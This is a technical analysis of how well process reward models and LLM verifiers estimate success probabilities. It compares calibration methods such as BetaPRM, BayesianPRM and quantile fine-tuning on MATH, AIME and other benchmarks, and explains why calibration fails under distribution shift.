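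Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to the PRM's poor ranking, which calibration can't repair. Poor ranking can't fully explain ReasonEval's result, because a network that ignored the hidden state and always predicted the generator's average success rate would have an ECE close to 0. An ECE of 0.199 on mostly familiar questions suggests that training itself went wrong. *Conditional Neural Optimal Transport for Predicting Cellular Phenotypes from Molecular Structure* (2026) describes this kind of two-network training as delicate and sometimes unstable, and Ma and colleagues had to choose different learning rates and layer sizes for different models.

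### BetaPRM learns from counts

A PRM can also learn a distribution during its original training, which makes a separate correction unnecessary. Li and colleagues did this with BetaPRM, the verifier they introduced in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*. For each prefix it predicts a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, described by a mean μ and a concentration κ. The mean serves as the ordinary score. The concentration determines how narrow the curve is, and the standard deviation is

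$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

With μ = 0.75, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.19, and a concentration of 48 gives 0.06.

The training labels are counts, *K* successes in *N* = 16 rollouts. BetaPRM learns by maximising the probability of the observed count,

$$P(K) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\mu\kappa,\ N-K+(1-\mu)\kappa)}{B(\mu\kappa,\ (1-\mu)\kappa)},$$

where *B* is the Beta function. The table shows what this does to the two predictions with a mean of 0.75.

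| Observed successes | Probability, κ = 4 | Probability, κ = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 9% | 19% |
| 4 of 16 | 1.5% | 0.03% |

The confident prediction does better if the count matches its mean and much worse if the count is far from it. A high concentration therefore helps BetaPRM only on the kinds of prefix it can predict well.

This loss also keeps sampling noise out of the predicted spread, unlike percentiles trained on measured rates. If similar prefixes all have a success probability of 0.5, their counts will still vary around 8 out of 16 by chance. The formula above already accounts for this variation, so the verifier can fit the counts with a very high concentration, meaning almost no uncertainty about the success probability itself.

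Li and colleagues weaken this advantage by adding a second term to the loss, proportional to |μ − *K*/*N*| × κ. This term penalises confidence whenever the mean differs from the measured rate, even if the difference is only noise. They report that leaving it out lowered accuracy by one percentage point when BetaPRM picked the best of 16 solutions.

BetaPRM was also better than a standard PRM at picking solutions, by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average depending on the underlying model, but Li and colleagues don't report a Brier score or an ECE. Qiao and colleagues measured both on image-based problems and found that BetaPRM was slightly worse calibrated than a standard PRM, with an average ECE of 0.286 against 0.257. One likely reason is that BetaPRM's counts come from the generators that labelled the training data, not from the generator in use.

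### BayesianPRM weights an ensemble

Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, is meant to handle both sources of error. Its 20 output heads share one language model, and each predicts a success probability *r*<sub>m</sub> for the prefix. To keep the heads from all learning the same function, each includes a fixed random network whose output it has to correct for. The final score is a weighted average of the 20 predictions, and two updates set the weights.

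The first update favours heads that explain the observed counts well. Starting from equal weights, it gives head *m* the weight

$$\alpha_m^{\text{rel}} \propto \bigl[r_m^{K}(1-r_m)^{N-K}\bigr]^{1/\beta_1}.$$

The update is Bayes' rule when β<sub>1</sub> = 1, and smaller values make it sharper. New prefixes have no counts, so a small extra network predicts the weights from the hidden state and the 20 predictions. Qiao and colleagues trained this network on data not used to train the heads.

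The second update moves weight towards the heads with lower predictions:

$$\alpha_m^{\text{hyb}} \propto \alpha_m^{\text{rel}}\,\exp(-r_m/\beta_2).$$

Suppose there are only two heads, predicting 0.8 and 0.6, and 12 of 16 rollouts succeeded. With β<sub>1</sub> = 1, the first update gives them weights of 0.66 and 0.34, so the score is 0.73, close to the measured rate of 0.75. Qiao and colleagues set β<sub>2</sub> to 0.05, so the second update multiplies the lower head's relative weight by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. The weights become 0.03 and 0.97, and the score falls to 0.61.

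The size of this reduction depends on how much the heads disagree. If they had predicted 0.80 and 0.78 with the same starting weights, the second update would have lowered the score by only about 0.002. Disagreement is a reasonable warning sign on unfamiliar problems, but if every head makes the same overestimate, the second update does not correct it.

The table shows average errors on four image-based benchmarks with InternVL3-8B as the generator. For the last two rows, Qiao and colleagues had this generator relabel the 20% of the data they set aside for calibration. The fine-tuning row shows results for Park and colleagues' quantile method, which Qiao and colleagues adapted to problems with images.

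| Verifier | Labels from the generator in use | Brier | Positive Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | none | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.257 |
| BetaPRM | none | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.286 |
| BayesianPRM | none | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.186 |
| Quantile fine-tuning | 20% of the data | 0.167 | 0.151 | 0.187 |
| BayesianPRM | 20% of the data | 0.123 | 0.110 | 0.126 |

BayesianPRM lowers the standard PRM's ECE by 28% without labels from the generator in use, and is about as well calibrated as quantile fine-tuning that uses them. When BayesianPRM also uses these labels, its errors are clearly lower than those of fine-tuning on all four benchmarks. So far, only its developers have made this comparison.

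The new labels lowered BayesianPRM's own ECE by a further third, from 0.186 to 0.126. Pessimism therefore only partly made up for not measuring how often the generator succeeds.

### Is deliberate pessimism calibration?

Unlike BayesianPRM's first update, the second doesn't learn from observed successes and failures. Its strength is set by hand, and it lowers the score whenever the heads disagree, even if the score was already correct. It is better described as a bias that offsets another bias. The offset can still reduce the error. When Qiao and colleagues removed the second update, all four calibration measures got worse on the MathVision benchmark.

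The positive Brier score measures only the error from overestimates, so subtracting it from the ordinary Brier score leaves the error from underestimates. With InternVL3-8B as the generator, BayesianPRM reduced the overestimate error from the standard PRM's 0.195 to 0.148, while the underestimate error rose from 0.014 to 0.025. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the overestimate error fell from 0.222 to 0.165, but the underestimate error rose from 0.027 to 0.056, cancelling about half of the improvement.

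A simpler correction, subtracting the same amount δ from every score, shows when pessimism backfires. If the scores are too high by *b* on average, the Brier score changes by

$$\delta^2 - 2\delta b.$$

This helps only if *b* is positive and δ is less than 2*b*. If a verifier's scores are already 0.1 too low on average, subtracting another 0.1 raises its Brier score by 0.03.

Some verifiers do report a whole distribution over success rates. When Math-Shepherd scored R1-Llama-8B's work on MATH500, its raw Brier score was 0.159, of which overestimates made up 0.058. For R1-Qwen-7B, the figures were 0.144 and 0.045. Underestimates account for about two thirds of the error in both cases, so lowering the scores would probably make them less accurate and waste samples on easy problems.

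Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their correction only adjusts downwards and that its best strength varies between datasets and generators. On MMStar, one of the four benchmarks, a weaker correction than their default led to better solutions.

Park and colleagues' low percentile is also cautious, but it can be checked against data, since about 10% of success rates should fall below the 10th percentile. The median is still available as a separate forecast. BayesianPRM could offer the same choice by reporting the score from before the second update alongside the final one. A small set of labels from the generator in use could also determine whether the correction should lower or raise the scores, because a negative β<sub>2</sub> in the same formula would raise them.

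## Do the gains hold on harder competition problems?

Fine-tuning and the transport map both made the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B more accurate on MATH500. Park et al. and Ma et al. also measured the model's errors on AIME24-25 after calibrating it only on MATH. Both used the same six generators, and Ma et al. took their prefixes and success rates from the data Park et al. released, so the results should be directly comparable.

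The table gives the ECE on AIME24-25.

| Generator | Park and colleagues: raw | Fine-tuned | Ma and colleagues: raw | Transport map | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.575 | 0.088 | 0.514 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.617 | 0.401 | 0.551 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.401 | 0.087 | 0.684 | 0.340 | 0.517 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.564 | 0.301 | 0.473 |
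| R1-Llama-8B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.765 | 0.396 | 0.416 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.770 | 0.423 | 0.433 |

Calibration lowers the ECE for every generator in both papers, but the remaining errors support opposite conclusions about whether the gains hold on harder problems. The ECE is at most 0.10 after fine-tuning, but at least 0.30 for five of the six generators after the transport map. R1-Qwen-7B solves 14% of AIME questions in a single attempt, but its ECE of 0.42 after the transport map, mostly from overestimates, suggests that its average predicted success rate is above 50%.

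The Brier scores show the same contrast. They range from 0.003 to 0.078 after fine-tuning, from 0.018 to 0.295 after the transport map, and from 0.27 to 0.33 after the linear head.

Ma and colleagues report that the transport map lowers the raw Brier score by an average of 66% on AIME and 44% on MATH500. The percentage is larger on AIME mainly because the raw error is larger there, so it doesn't show that the method works better on harder problems. For R1-Qwen-7B, the Brier score on AIME falls from 0.716 to 0.295, which is still more than twice the 0.123 the method reaches on MATH500. Ma and colleagues list sensitivity to a change in the problems as a limitation of their method.

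The linear head's predictions hardly vary with the generator. Its errors on AIME are almost all overestimates, so its average prediction is roughly the ECE plus the success rate, which is between 0.5 and 0.6 for each of the six generators. For Llama-3.2-1B, it predicts a success rate of about one half, while the real rate is about one in 240. If the head had learned even the generators' very different success rates on MATH500, its predictions would vary more. This again suggests that the head trained badly, not just that it generalised badly.

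### Calibrating on MATH can make AIME errors worse

The gains are less consistent with the other two PRMs. Ma and colleagues found that the transport map lowered ReasonEval's Brier score on AIME by 44% on average, but raised it from 0.453 to 0.547 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The map raised Math-Shepherd's Brier score for four of the six generators, and the linear head raised it for all six.

| Generator | Math-Shepherd, raw: Brier | After transport map | After linear head |
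|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.242 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.184 | 0.201 | 0.371 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.357 | 0.585 | 0.384 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.288 | 0.263 | 0.327 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.175 | 0.428 | 0.312 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.172 | 0.466 | 0.310 |

Calibration on AIME worsens most for the two R1 models, and their results on MATH may explain why. Math-Shepherd's raw scores for these models were mostly too low on MATH, so a method that fits MATH well has to raise them. The raw scores on AIME were already too high, so raising them there too would add to the error. For R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE on AIME rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

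Park and colleagues report a much better result for Math-Shepherd, with errors on AIME averaging near zero after fine-tuning. The papers therefore disagree about more than one PRM.

### The papers disagree before any calibration

Park and colleagues report a raw Brier score of 0.41 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, while Ma and colleagues report 0.72. Both papers describe the same PRM scoring the same generator on the same exams, and they share an author, Kristjan Greenewald, but neither explains the difference.

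Arithmetic can rule out some of the possible causes. When nearly all scores are too high, the ECE is about equal to the average score minus the average success rate. This applies to AIME, where overestimates account for at least 96% of every raw Brier score in both papers. The success rates should be the same in both papers because they come from the same released data. The PRM's average score was therefore higher in the later paper by roughly the difference between the two raw ECEs, which is 0.21 to 0.34 depending on the generator.

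The calibration methods can't explain a difference in raw scores, because raw scores are taken before calibration. The choice of bins can't explain it either, because the Brier scores, which don't use bins, differ just as much. If only one paper included bare questions, which the PRM scores close to 1, its average would rise by at most about 0.05, because a typical solution has 20 or more steps and would add only one bare question.

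The remaining possible differences are the text given to the PRM and the selection of prefixes. Park and colleagues say they followed each PRM's official prompt format. Ma and colleagues say they computed the hidden states in advance, but they don't describe the prompt. A different instruction before the question, or a different marker after each step, could shift every score. Selecting more prefixes from the start of each solution could also raise the average, since early steps leave less room for visible mistakes. However, both papers describe using every prefix, so any difference in selection would be undocumented.

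The other PRMs give another hint that the scoring differed. Park and colleagues found ReasonEval fairly well calibrated as released, and Math-Shepherd about as overconfident as the Qwen PRM. Ma and colleagues found nearly the reverse on AIME:

| PRM as released | Raw ECE on AIME, six generators |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| ReasonEval | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.22 to 0.53 |

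For each R1 model, the ECEs of the Qwen PRM and ReasonEval differ by less than 0.004, despite their different training. A formatting problem that affected some PRMs more than others could reorder them like this, whereas a change that affected all three equally would not. The two papers don't contain enough detail to establish the cause, but running a few dozen of the released prefixes through both sets of code and comparing the raw scores would probably reveal it.

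Whatever the cause, it may not explain the gap after calibration. If the later paper's scores were higher throughout, the same shift would have appeared on MATH, and calibration could have removed it. A fault that destroyed information in the hidden states would be more serious, because no calibration method could recover it.

Another difference between the methods that could matter on AIME is that Park and colleagues apparently used LoRA to change some of the PRM's attention layers, while Ma and colleagues left the PRM frozen. Hidden states trained for grading steps might contain too little information about a question's difficulty, and LoRA could bring more of it into the last layer. Nobody has tested this explanation. Repeating the fine-tuning with the attention layers frozen and everything else unchanged would test it.

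### How much of the result is a low success rate?

The low errors after fine-tuning look less impressive beside a verifier that always predicts 0, whose ECE equals the average success rate. The table compares the fine-tuned PRM with this baseline and with one that always predicts the generator's average success rate on MATH500. The second is a better guide to what someone might predict without having seen any AIME results.

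| Generator | Always 0: ECE | Always the MATH500 average: ECE | Fine-tuned PRM: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.004 | 0.221 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.027 | 0.439 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.093 | 0.604 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.089 | 0.711 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.078 | 0.595 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.141 | 0.615 | 0.069 |

The fine-tuned PRM clearly beats always predicting 0 for only one of the six generators, R1-Qwen-7B. For four others the two are within 0.01 of each other, and for Llama-3.1-8B always predicting 0 is better. The transport map does worse than always predicting 0 for all six. It also does worse on the quantile loss, the measure that best suits its output. For R1-Qwen-7B, its quantile loss is 0.18, while always predicting 0 would give about 0.07.

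The constants in the table are estimates, because neither paper reports the average success rate of its AIME prefixes. They use the success rate of a single attempt from the question alone, whereas the calibration errors are averages over prefixes. If every solution had the same number of steps, the two success rates would match apart from sampling noise, because a generator's own next step doesn't change its chance of success on average. But longer solutions contribute more prefixes. Suppose a generator succeeds in 10% of attempts, its correct solutions take 10 steps and its wrong ones take 30, and the outcome is already certain after the first step. Then only 1 prefix in 28, or 3.6%, leads to a correct solution. If wrong solutions also tend to be longer on AIME, always predicting 0 would do even better than the table suggests.

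Always predicting 0 gives a Brier score equal to the average squared success rate, which can't exceed the average success rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate is 0.027, so always predicting 0 scores better than the fine-tuned PRM, which scored 0.041. For R1-Llama-8B, the average success rate is 0.078, the same as the PRM's score, so always predicting 0 does at least as well, to within rounding.

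The Brier score for always predicting 0 also has a lower limit. Wherever the PRM's prediction is too low, predicting 0 would miss by at least as much, so the score can't be smaller than the part of the PRM's Brier score that comes from underestimates. For Llama-3.2-1B, always predicting 0 would score between 0.002 and 0.004. The PRM's 0.003 is in the same range, so its nearly perfect score isn't evidence that it can tell one AIME prefix from another. For R1-Qwen-7B, always predicting 0 would score between 0.036 and 0.141, which is too wide a range to tell whether the PRM's 0.069 is better.

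Fine-tuning achieved something on AIME, even though always predicting 0 also works there. That constant works only because the generators nearly always fail on AIME, which the PRM could not have learned from MATH. On MATH500, always predicting 0 would have an ECE of 0.76 for R1-Qwen-7B. The fine-tuned PRM does reasonably well on both benchmarks, which no constant could do.

The ECE even gives a minimum for how far its predictions moved. A verifier's average prediction can't differ from the average success rate by more than its ECE. For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the success rate is 0.756 and the ECE is 0.086, so the average prediction is at least 0.67. On AIME, the same calculation gives at most 0.21. Between the two benchmarks, the average prediction therefore fell by at least 0.46. The minimum fall for Llama-3.2-1B is 0.12, from at least 0.13 to less than 0.01. (These figures again assume that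 prefixes succeed about as often as single attempts.)

So the fine-tuned PRM responds to difficulty, but a coarse response would be enough to produce these results. MATH contains level 5 questions that most of these generators often fail, and a PRM could learn from them that certain kinds of questions usually lead to failure. It could then give almost every AIME question a prediction near 0. The median output makes this easier because it drops to 0 when most similar prefixes fail. A user could learn from such a verifier that AIME is harder than MATH, but might learn very little about which AIME questions are worth more attempts.

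### High scores are still unreliable

Overall ECE is also a poor measure of calibration on the few AIME prefixes that receive high scores. ACE is more sensitive to these prefixes because it weights all bins equally.

| Generator | Raw PRM: ACE | Fine-tuned PRM: ACE | Fine-tuned PRM: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.087 |
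| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.069 |

Fine-tuning lowers ACE for all six generators, though only slightly for Llama-3.1-8B. A hypothetical example shows how a verifier can have both an ECE near 0.08 and an ACE near 0.40. Suppose 90% of prefixes fall in the lowest of ten bins, where predictions are off by 0.03, and the other 10% are spread over the remaining nine bins, with predictions off by 0.44 in each. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.07, and the ACE is (0.03 + 9 × 0.44)/10 = 0.40.

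For Llama-3.1-8B, overestimates account for 86% of the fine-tuned PRM's Brier score, so the errors in the upper bins are probably overestimates too. If so, a prediction of 0.7 in the invented example would correspond to an actual success rate of about 0.26. A verifier can score the great majority of hopeless prefixes correctly and still be badly wrong when its score would make an adaptive method stop sampling.

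For the R1 models, by contrast, fine-tuning raised the share of the PRM's Brier score that comes from underestimates from 3% or 4% to 62% for R1-Llama-8B and 51% for R1-Qwen-7B. The correction sometimes went too far, giving predictions near 0 to some prefixes that often lead to a right answer. If a system uses the score to decide whether to abandon a partial solution, such an error could make it discard correct work.

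ACE may be unreliable on such a small test because a bin might contain only a few prefixes, possibly all from the same question.

### What 60 questions can show

If Park and colleagues sampled about 160 prefixes per question, as they did for their calibration set, each generator has about 9,600 from the 60 AIME questions. With the same illustrative correlation of 0.5 between the PRM's errors on prefixes of one question, the earlier formula for correlated prefixes gives

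$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{60 \times 160}{1 + 159 \times 0.5} \approx 119.$$

The 9,600 prefixes would provide about as much information as 120 independent ones. A confidence interval for the average error that ignored the correlation between prefixes of the same question would be about nine times too narrow. Park and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals for their Brier scores, but don't say whether they accounted for this correlation.

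The success rates are also uncertain as a guide to other exams. R1-Qwen-7B solves 14% of the questions on average. Its success must vary between questions, and the extreme case is that it always solves some and never solves the others. The standard error of the average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{60}} \approx 0.045,$$

so a 95% interval would run from about 5% to 23%. The real interval is narrower because many questions are solved only some of the time. But the worst case is wide enough to matter, since half its width, 0.09, exceeds the fine-tuned PRM's whole ECE of 0.07. One more always-solvable question in the set would move the average by 0.017.

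Testing six generators on the same 60 questions isn't equivalent to having 360 questions. If the PRM rates a question as easy but it is hard for all six generators, that question adds to the error six times. Agreement between the generators does show that the result doesn't depend on one model.

Llama-3.2-1B provides the least information. Park and colleagues estimated its success rate from 64 attempts at each question, or 3,840 in total, and found a rate of 0.42%, which is 16 correct attempts. Its calibration result therefore rests almost entirely on failures, and there are too few successes to show whether the verifier can recognise the rare promising prefix.

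#### Could the models have seen the questions?

Another concern is that the generators or the PRM could have been trained on AIME 2024, whose questions and solutions were online while developers were still training some of these models. The 2025 exams took place in February 2025, after the release of all six generators and the PRM, so the models can't have been trained on those 30 questions, though they could have been trained on similar older ones.

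A generator that had memorised answers would succeed more often than the questions' difficulty suggests. A PRM calibrated on MATH would then tend to underestimate the generator's success rate on the 2024 questions. Comparing calibration errors between the years could reveal this, but neither paper reports them separately for each year.

Park and colleagues report success rates for 2024 alone and for 2024 and 2025 combined, which is enough to calculate the rates for 2025.

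| Generator | Solved, AIME 2024 | Solved, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.6% | 9.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 13.5% | 14.7% |

The four strongest generators show little sign of memorisation, and the R1 models do better on the newer exams. The two Llama models do much better on the 2024 exams, but not necessarily because they had seen the questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 92 of 1,920 attempts right on the 2024 exams and 11 of 1,920 on the 2025 exams. Each question has 64 attempts, so two easy questions could account for all 92. Similar success rates in both years make it less likely that memorised answers explain the calibration results, but they don't rule out contamination, since the 2025 questions might have been easier for these models.

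### What a decisive test would report

Existing data could supply much of what is missing. The average success rate of the AIME prefixes would replace the estimates above with exact baselines for always predicting 0 and for always predicting the AIME average. An AUROC well above 0.5 on AIME alone would show that the PRM can distinguish promising AIME prefixes from hopeless ones. It would be best to compute the AUROC both between questions and between prefixes of the same question, because a verifier may distinguish prefixes in one case but not the other.

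The closest evidence so far comes from a sampling experiment by Park and colleagues, which used a fine-tuned PRM's 10th-percentile prediction for the question alone to set the number of samples, up to 64. For R1-Qwen-7B, the average was 20 samples on MATH500 and 62 on AIME. The PRM clearly separated the two benchmarks, but it gave nearly every AIME question close to the maximum. The eight-rollout labels may partly explain this, since they push the 10th percentile to 0 for hard questions.

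Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions. This means drawing 60 questions at random with replacement, keeping all the prefixes of each question drawn, recalculating the ECE, and repeating the process a few thousand times. More questions would also help. Cutting the worst-case standard error for R1-Qwen-7B's success rate from 0.045 to 0.02 would take about 300 questions, or ten years of AIME exams. Older exams are partly in MATH and widely available online, so several recent competitions of similar difficulty, including the 2026 AIME, would be a better source.

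The results depend just as much on the choice of generators. All six in these tests fail most AIME questions, so any method that lowers scores enough will look good. The strongest current models solve nearly all of AIME, and a PRM that has learned to associate difficult-looking questions with failure would underestimate them. But in a test on those models, any method that raises scores enough would look good, because always predicting 1 would give a very low ECE. Generators that solve about half of the questions would be the most informative, because always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would then give an ECE of about 0.5.

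Qiao and colleagues came closer to this in 2026, when they refitted the quantile fine-tuning method for InternVL3-8B and experimented on image-based problems. Their generator solves 30% to 66% of the problems in each benchmark, so always predicting 0 would be inaccurate. They did not test AIME.

| Benchmark | Solved in one attempt | Always 0: ECE | Fine-tuned PRM: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
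| MathVerse (vision only) | 45% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| MathVista | 66% | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| MMStar | 66% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The fine-tuned PRM beats the constant on all four, three of them by a wide margin. Yet its ECE is between 0.14 and 0.21, higher than any of the six fine-tuned results on AIME, even though its calibration set was far larger. Overestimates still make up 90% of its average Brier score. The problems, PRM and generator all differ from those in the AIME results, so the comparison can't show that the AIME errors would be this large if the success rate there weren't so low. It does show that fine-tuning can leave substantial overestimates on unfamiliar problems of moderate difficulty.

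Qiao and colleagues trained each model three times, and the standard deviation of the ECE across runs was 0.01 to 0.03. This measures the randomness of training but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. They left the transport map out of the comparison because its official implementation had not been released, so their experiments can't help resolve the disagreement over AIME.

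## Why does calibration break on new problems, and what repairs it?

Moving a calibrated verifier to a new task can change the kinds of questions, the share of correct answers, or the model that generates the answers. Each change affects a calibrated score differently, and a remedy for one can do harm when the cause is another.

### Three changes that can undo calibration

In covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but each answer or prefix keeps the same chance of success. A verifier that gave every case its exact success probability would stay calibrated. A score that is right only on average, like the earlier 0.6 that covered success rates of 90% and 30%, can become wrong when the mix changes.

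Under label shift, the share of correct answers changes, but correct answers and wrong answers each look the same to the verifier as before. Even probabilities that were exact before the shift become wrong. For example, if an answer looks equally typical of correct and wrong answers, its probability of being correct equals the overall share of correct answers, so its score has to change when that share does. The same is true of every score strictly between 0 and 1.

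When the generator changes, the probability that a prefix leads to a correct answer changes too, so reweighting old rollouts can't replace collecting new ones. For finished answers, a new generator changes only which answers the verifier scores.

| What changes | What stays the same | Calibrated scores | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of questions | Each case's chance of success | Can fail | Stay exact |
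| Share of correct answers | What correct and wrong answers look like | Fail | Become wrong |
| Generator, for finished answers | Whether each answer is correct | Can fail | Stay exact |
| Generator, for prefixes | The text of each prefix | Usually fail | Usually become wrong |

Moving from MATH to AIME changes both the questions and the share of correct answers. Park and colleagues apparently fitted a separate verifier for each generator, so their AIME results don't include the effect of switching to a new generator.

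### Correcting for a new share of correct answers

Label shift has an exact correction. Let π be the share of correct answers in the calibration set and *s* a calibrated score. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with this score is correct:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If the first fraction on the right is the same for the new problems, only the second one changes. With π′ as the new share, taking logarithms gives the corrected score *s*′:

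$$\operatorname{logit}(s') = \operatorname{logit}(s) + \operatorname{logit}(\pi') - \operatorname{logit}(\pi).$$

This correction might apply to FxAI-DM, which Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated on MATH answers, 36% of which were correct. They later used it to score Qwen3-1.7B's answers to problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly fails, and only 17% of those answers were correct. The logits of the two shares are −0.58 and −1.59, so the correction would lower the log-odds of every score by 1.01. A score of 0.50 would become σ(−1.01) = 0.27, while 0.90 would become 0.77 and 0.10 would become 0.04.

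Uncorrected scores on these hard problems averaged 0.28, which is 0.11 too high. The ECE was also 0.11, so the scores were too high across almost the whole range.

The new share alone could produce an error of this size. On the MATH answers used for calibration, FxAI-DM had an AUROC of 0.877. If the log-odds of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, calibrated scores with that AUROC average about 0.63 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. With 17% correct answers, the overall average would be

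$$0.17 \times 0.63 + 0.83 \times 0.21 = 0.28,$$

which is the average that Agnihotri and Kapoor observed. They did not try the correction, and instead propose refitting on about a hundred labelled hard answers, which they have not yet done. The correction needs some labels too, because someone has to measure the new share. With 100 labels, an estimate of 17% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. An error of that size in either direction would turn a score of 0.50 into 0.21 or 0.32 instead of 0.27.

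The correction assumes that correct answers and wrong answers each get the same spread of scores as before, which may not hold on harder problems. A wrong answer to an easy problem often contains an obvious mistake. On a hard problem, a wrong answer may depend on a false step that looks plausible, and a correct answer may use a method that the verifier doesn't recognise. The scores of correct and wrong answers then move closer together.

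AUROC doesn't depend on the share of correct answers, so it would stay the same under pure label shift. For Qwen3-1.7B's answers, FxAI-DM's AUROC was 0.956 on the full set of training problems and 0.89 on the hard ones, so more than the share changed between the two sets. Moving all the log-odds by the same amount doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't restore the lost separation between correct and incorrect answers.

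The correction helps little if the scores hardly vary. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gives bare questions nearly identical scores. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the generator, rescaling on MATH would turn those scores into about 0.80, and the correction for AIME would turn them all into 0.09. That is the right average for AIME, but it doesn't distinguish one question from another.

### From mathematics to other subjects

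Agnihotri and Kapoor also took the two-parameter Platt scaling fitted on MATH and tested it on other subjects, using 1,024 answers each from MMLU-Pro (academic multiple-choice questions), IFEval (following instructions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MBPP+ (short Python programs). They compared FxAI-DM with its base model, Qwen3.8-27B, used as an ordinary judge. The table gives the ECE.

| Subject | Correct answers | FxAI-DM: raw | MATH fit | 100 labels from the subject | Qwen3.8-27B: raw | MATH fit |
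|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | – | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | – | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| IFEval | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | – | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| GPQA | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 60% | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The MATH fit lowers FxAI-DM's ECE on all four new subjects, by 0.01 to 0.03. It halves the ordinary judge's ECE on MATH itself but raises it on all four new subjects, by up to 0.10. A good fit on one subject is therefore no evidence that the same parameters will help on another. The ordinary judge's fit lowers high scores much more than FxAI-DM's does. This probably hurt most on IFEval because many of the judge's scores there were already too low.

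Code also shows how the base-rate correction can go wrong. More answers are correct on code than on MATH, so the formula would raise the log-odds of every score by 0.98. But FxAI-DM's high scores on code are already too high. It gave 487 of the 1,024 programs a raw score above 0.9, and only 74% of those were correct. After the MATH fit, these programs still score at least 0.85. The base-rate correction would raise that to at least 0.94, making nearly half of the code scores less accurate. This happens because FxAI-DM scores wrong programs higher than wrong solutions to MATH problems.

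Labels from the new subject make such an assumption unnecessary. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled programs lowered the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090 and beat the MATH fit in 19 of 20 random splits. Some of the remaining 0.090 is probably sampling noise, because with about 500 test answers spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an ECE of a few hundredths.

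### What new labels can't fix

New labels can show that programs scored around 0.95 are correct only 74% of the time. They can't show which of those programs are wrong. If all 487 programs had scored exactly 0.95, the average squared error against right-or-wrong outcomes would be

$$(0.95 - 0.74)^2 + 0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.044 + 0.192 = 0.236.$$

Lowering the score to 0.74 removes the 0.044. The other 0.192, about four fifths of the total, remains no matter how many labels the fit uses.

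Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the verifier's lack of information. A model that reads a program without running it may miss an edge case that makes the program fail a hidden test, and some GPQA questions require knowledge that a 27-billion-parameter model lacks. Running the tests or using a more knowledgeable verifier would add the missing information, whereas recalibration only makes the verifier's confidence reflect that the information is missing.

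A low score after recalibration can therefore mean that the answer looks wrong, or that the verifier can't separate correct from incorrect answers of this kind. AUROC within the new subject helps distinguish the two. If AUROC is high but ECE is poor, recalibrating on new labels can fix most of the problem. If AUROC is close to 0.5, recalibrating can only bring the scores close to the average success rate.

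### What the conformal guarantee covers

Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for sampling with a calibrated PRM. They treat its prediction for percentile β as a cautious estimate of a question's success probability, then sample enough solutions to include a correct one with probability *C* if the estimate is right. Suppose the prediction is no higher than the true probability for a share 1 − β of questions. Those questions succeed with probability at least *C*, and the others might never succeed, so the average over all questions is at least

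$$C(1-\beta) = 0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.89$$

for *C* = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the values they use in their experiments. This is an average, so it doesn't guarantee an 89% chance of success on any particular question.

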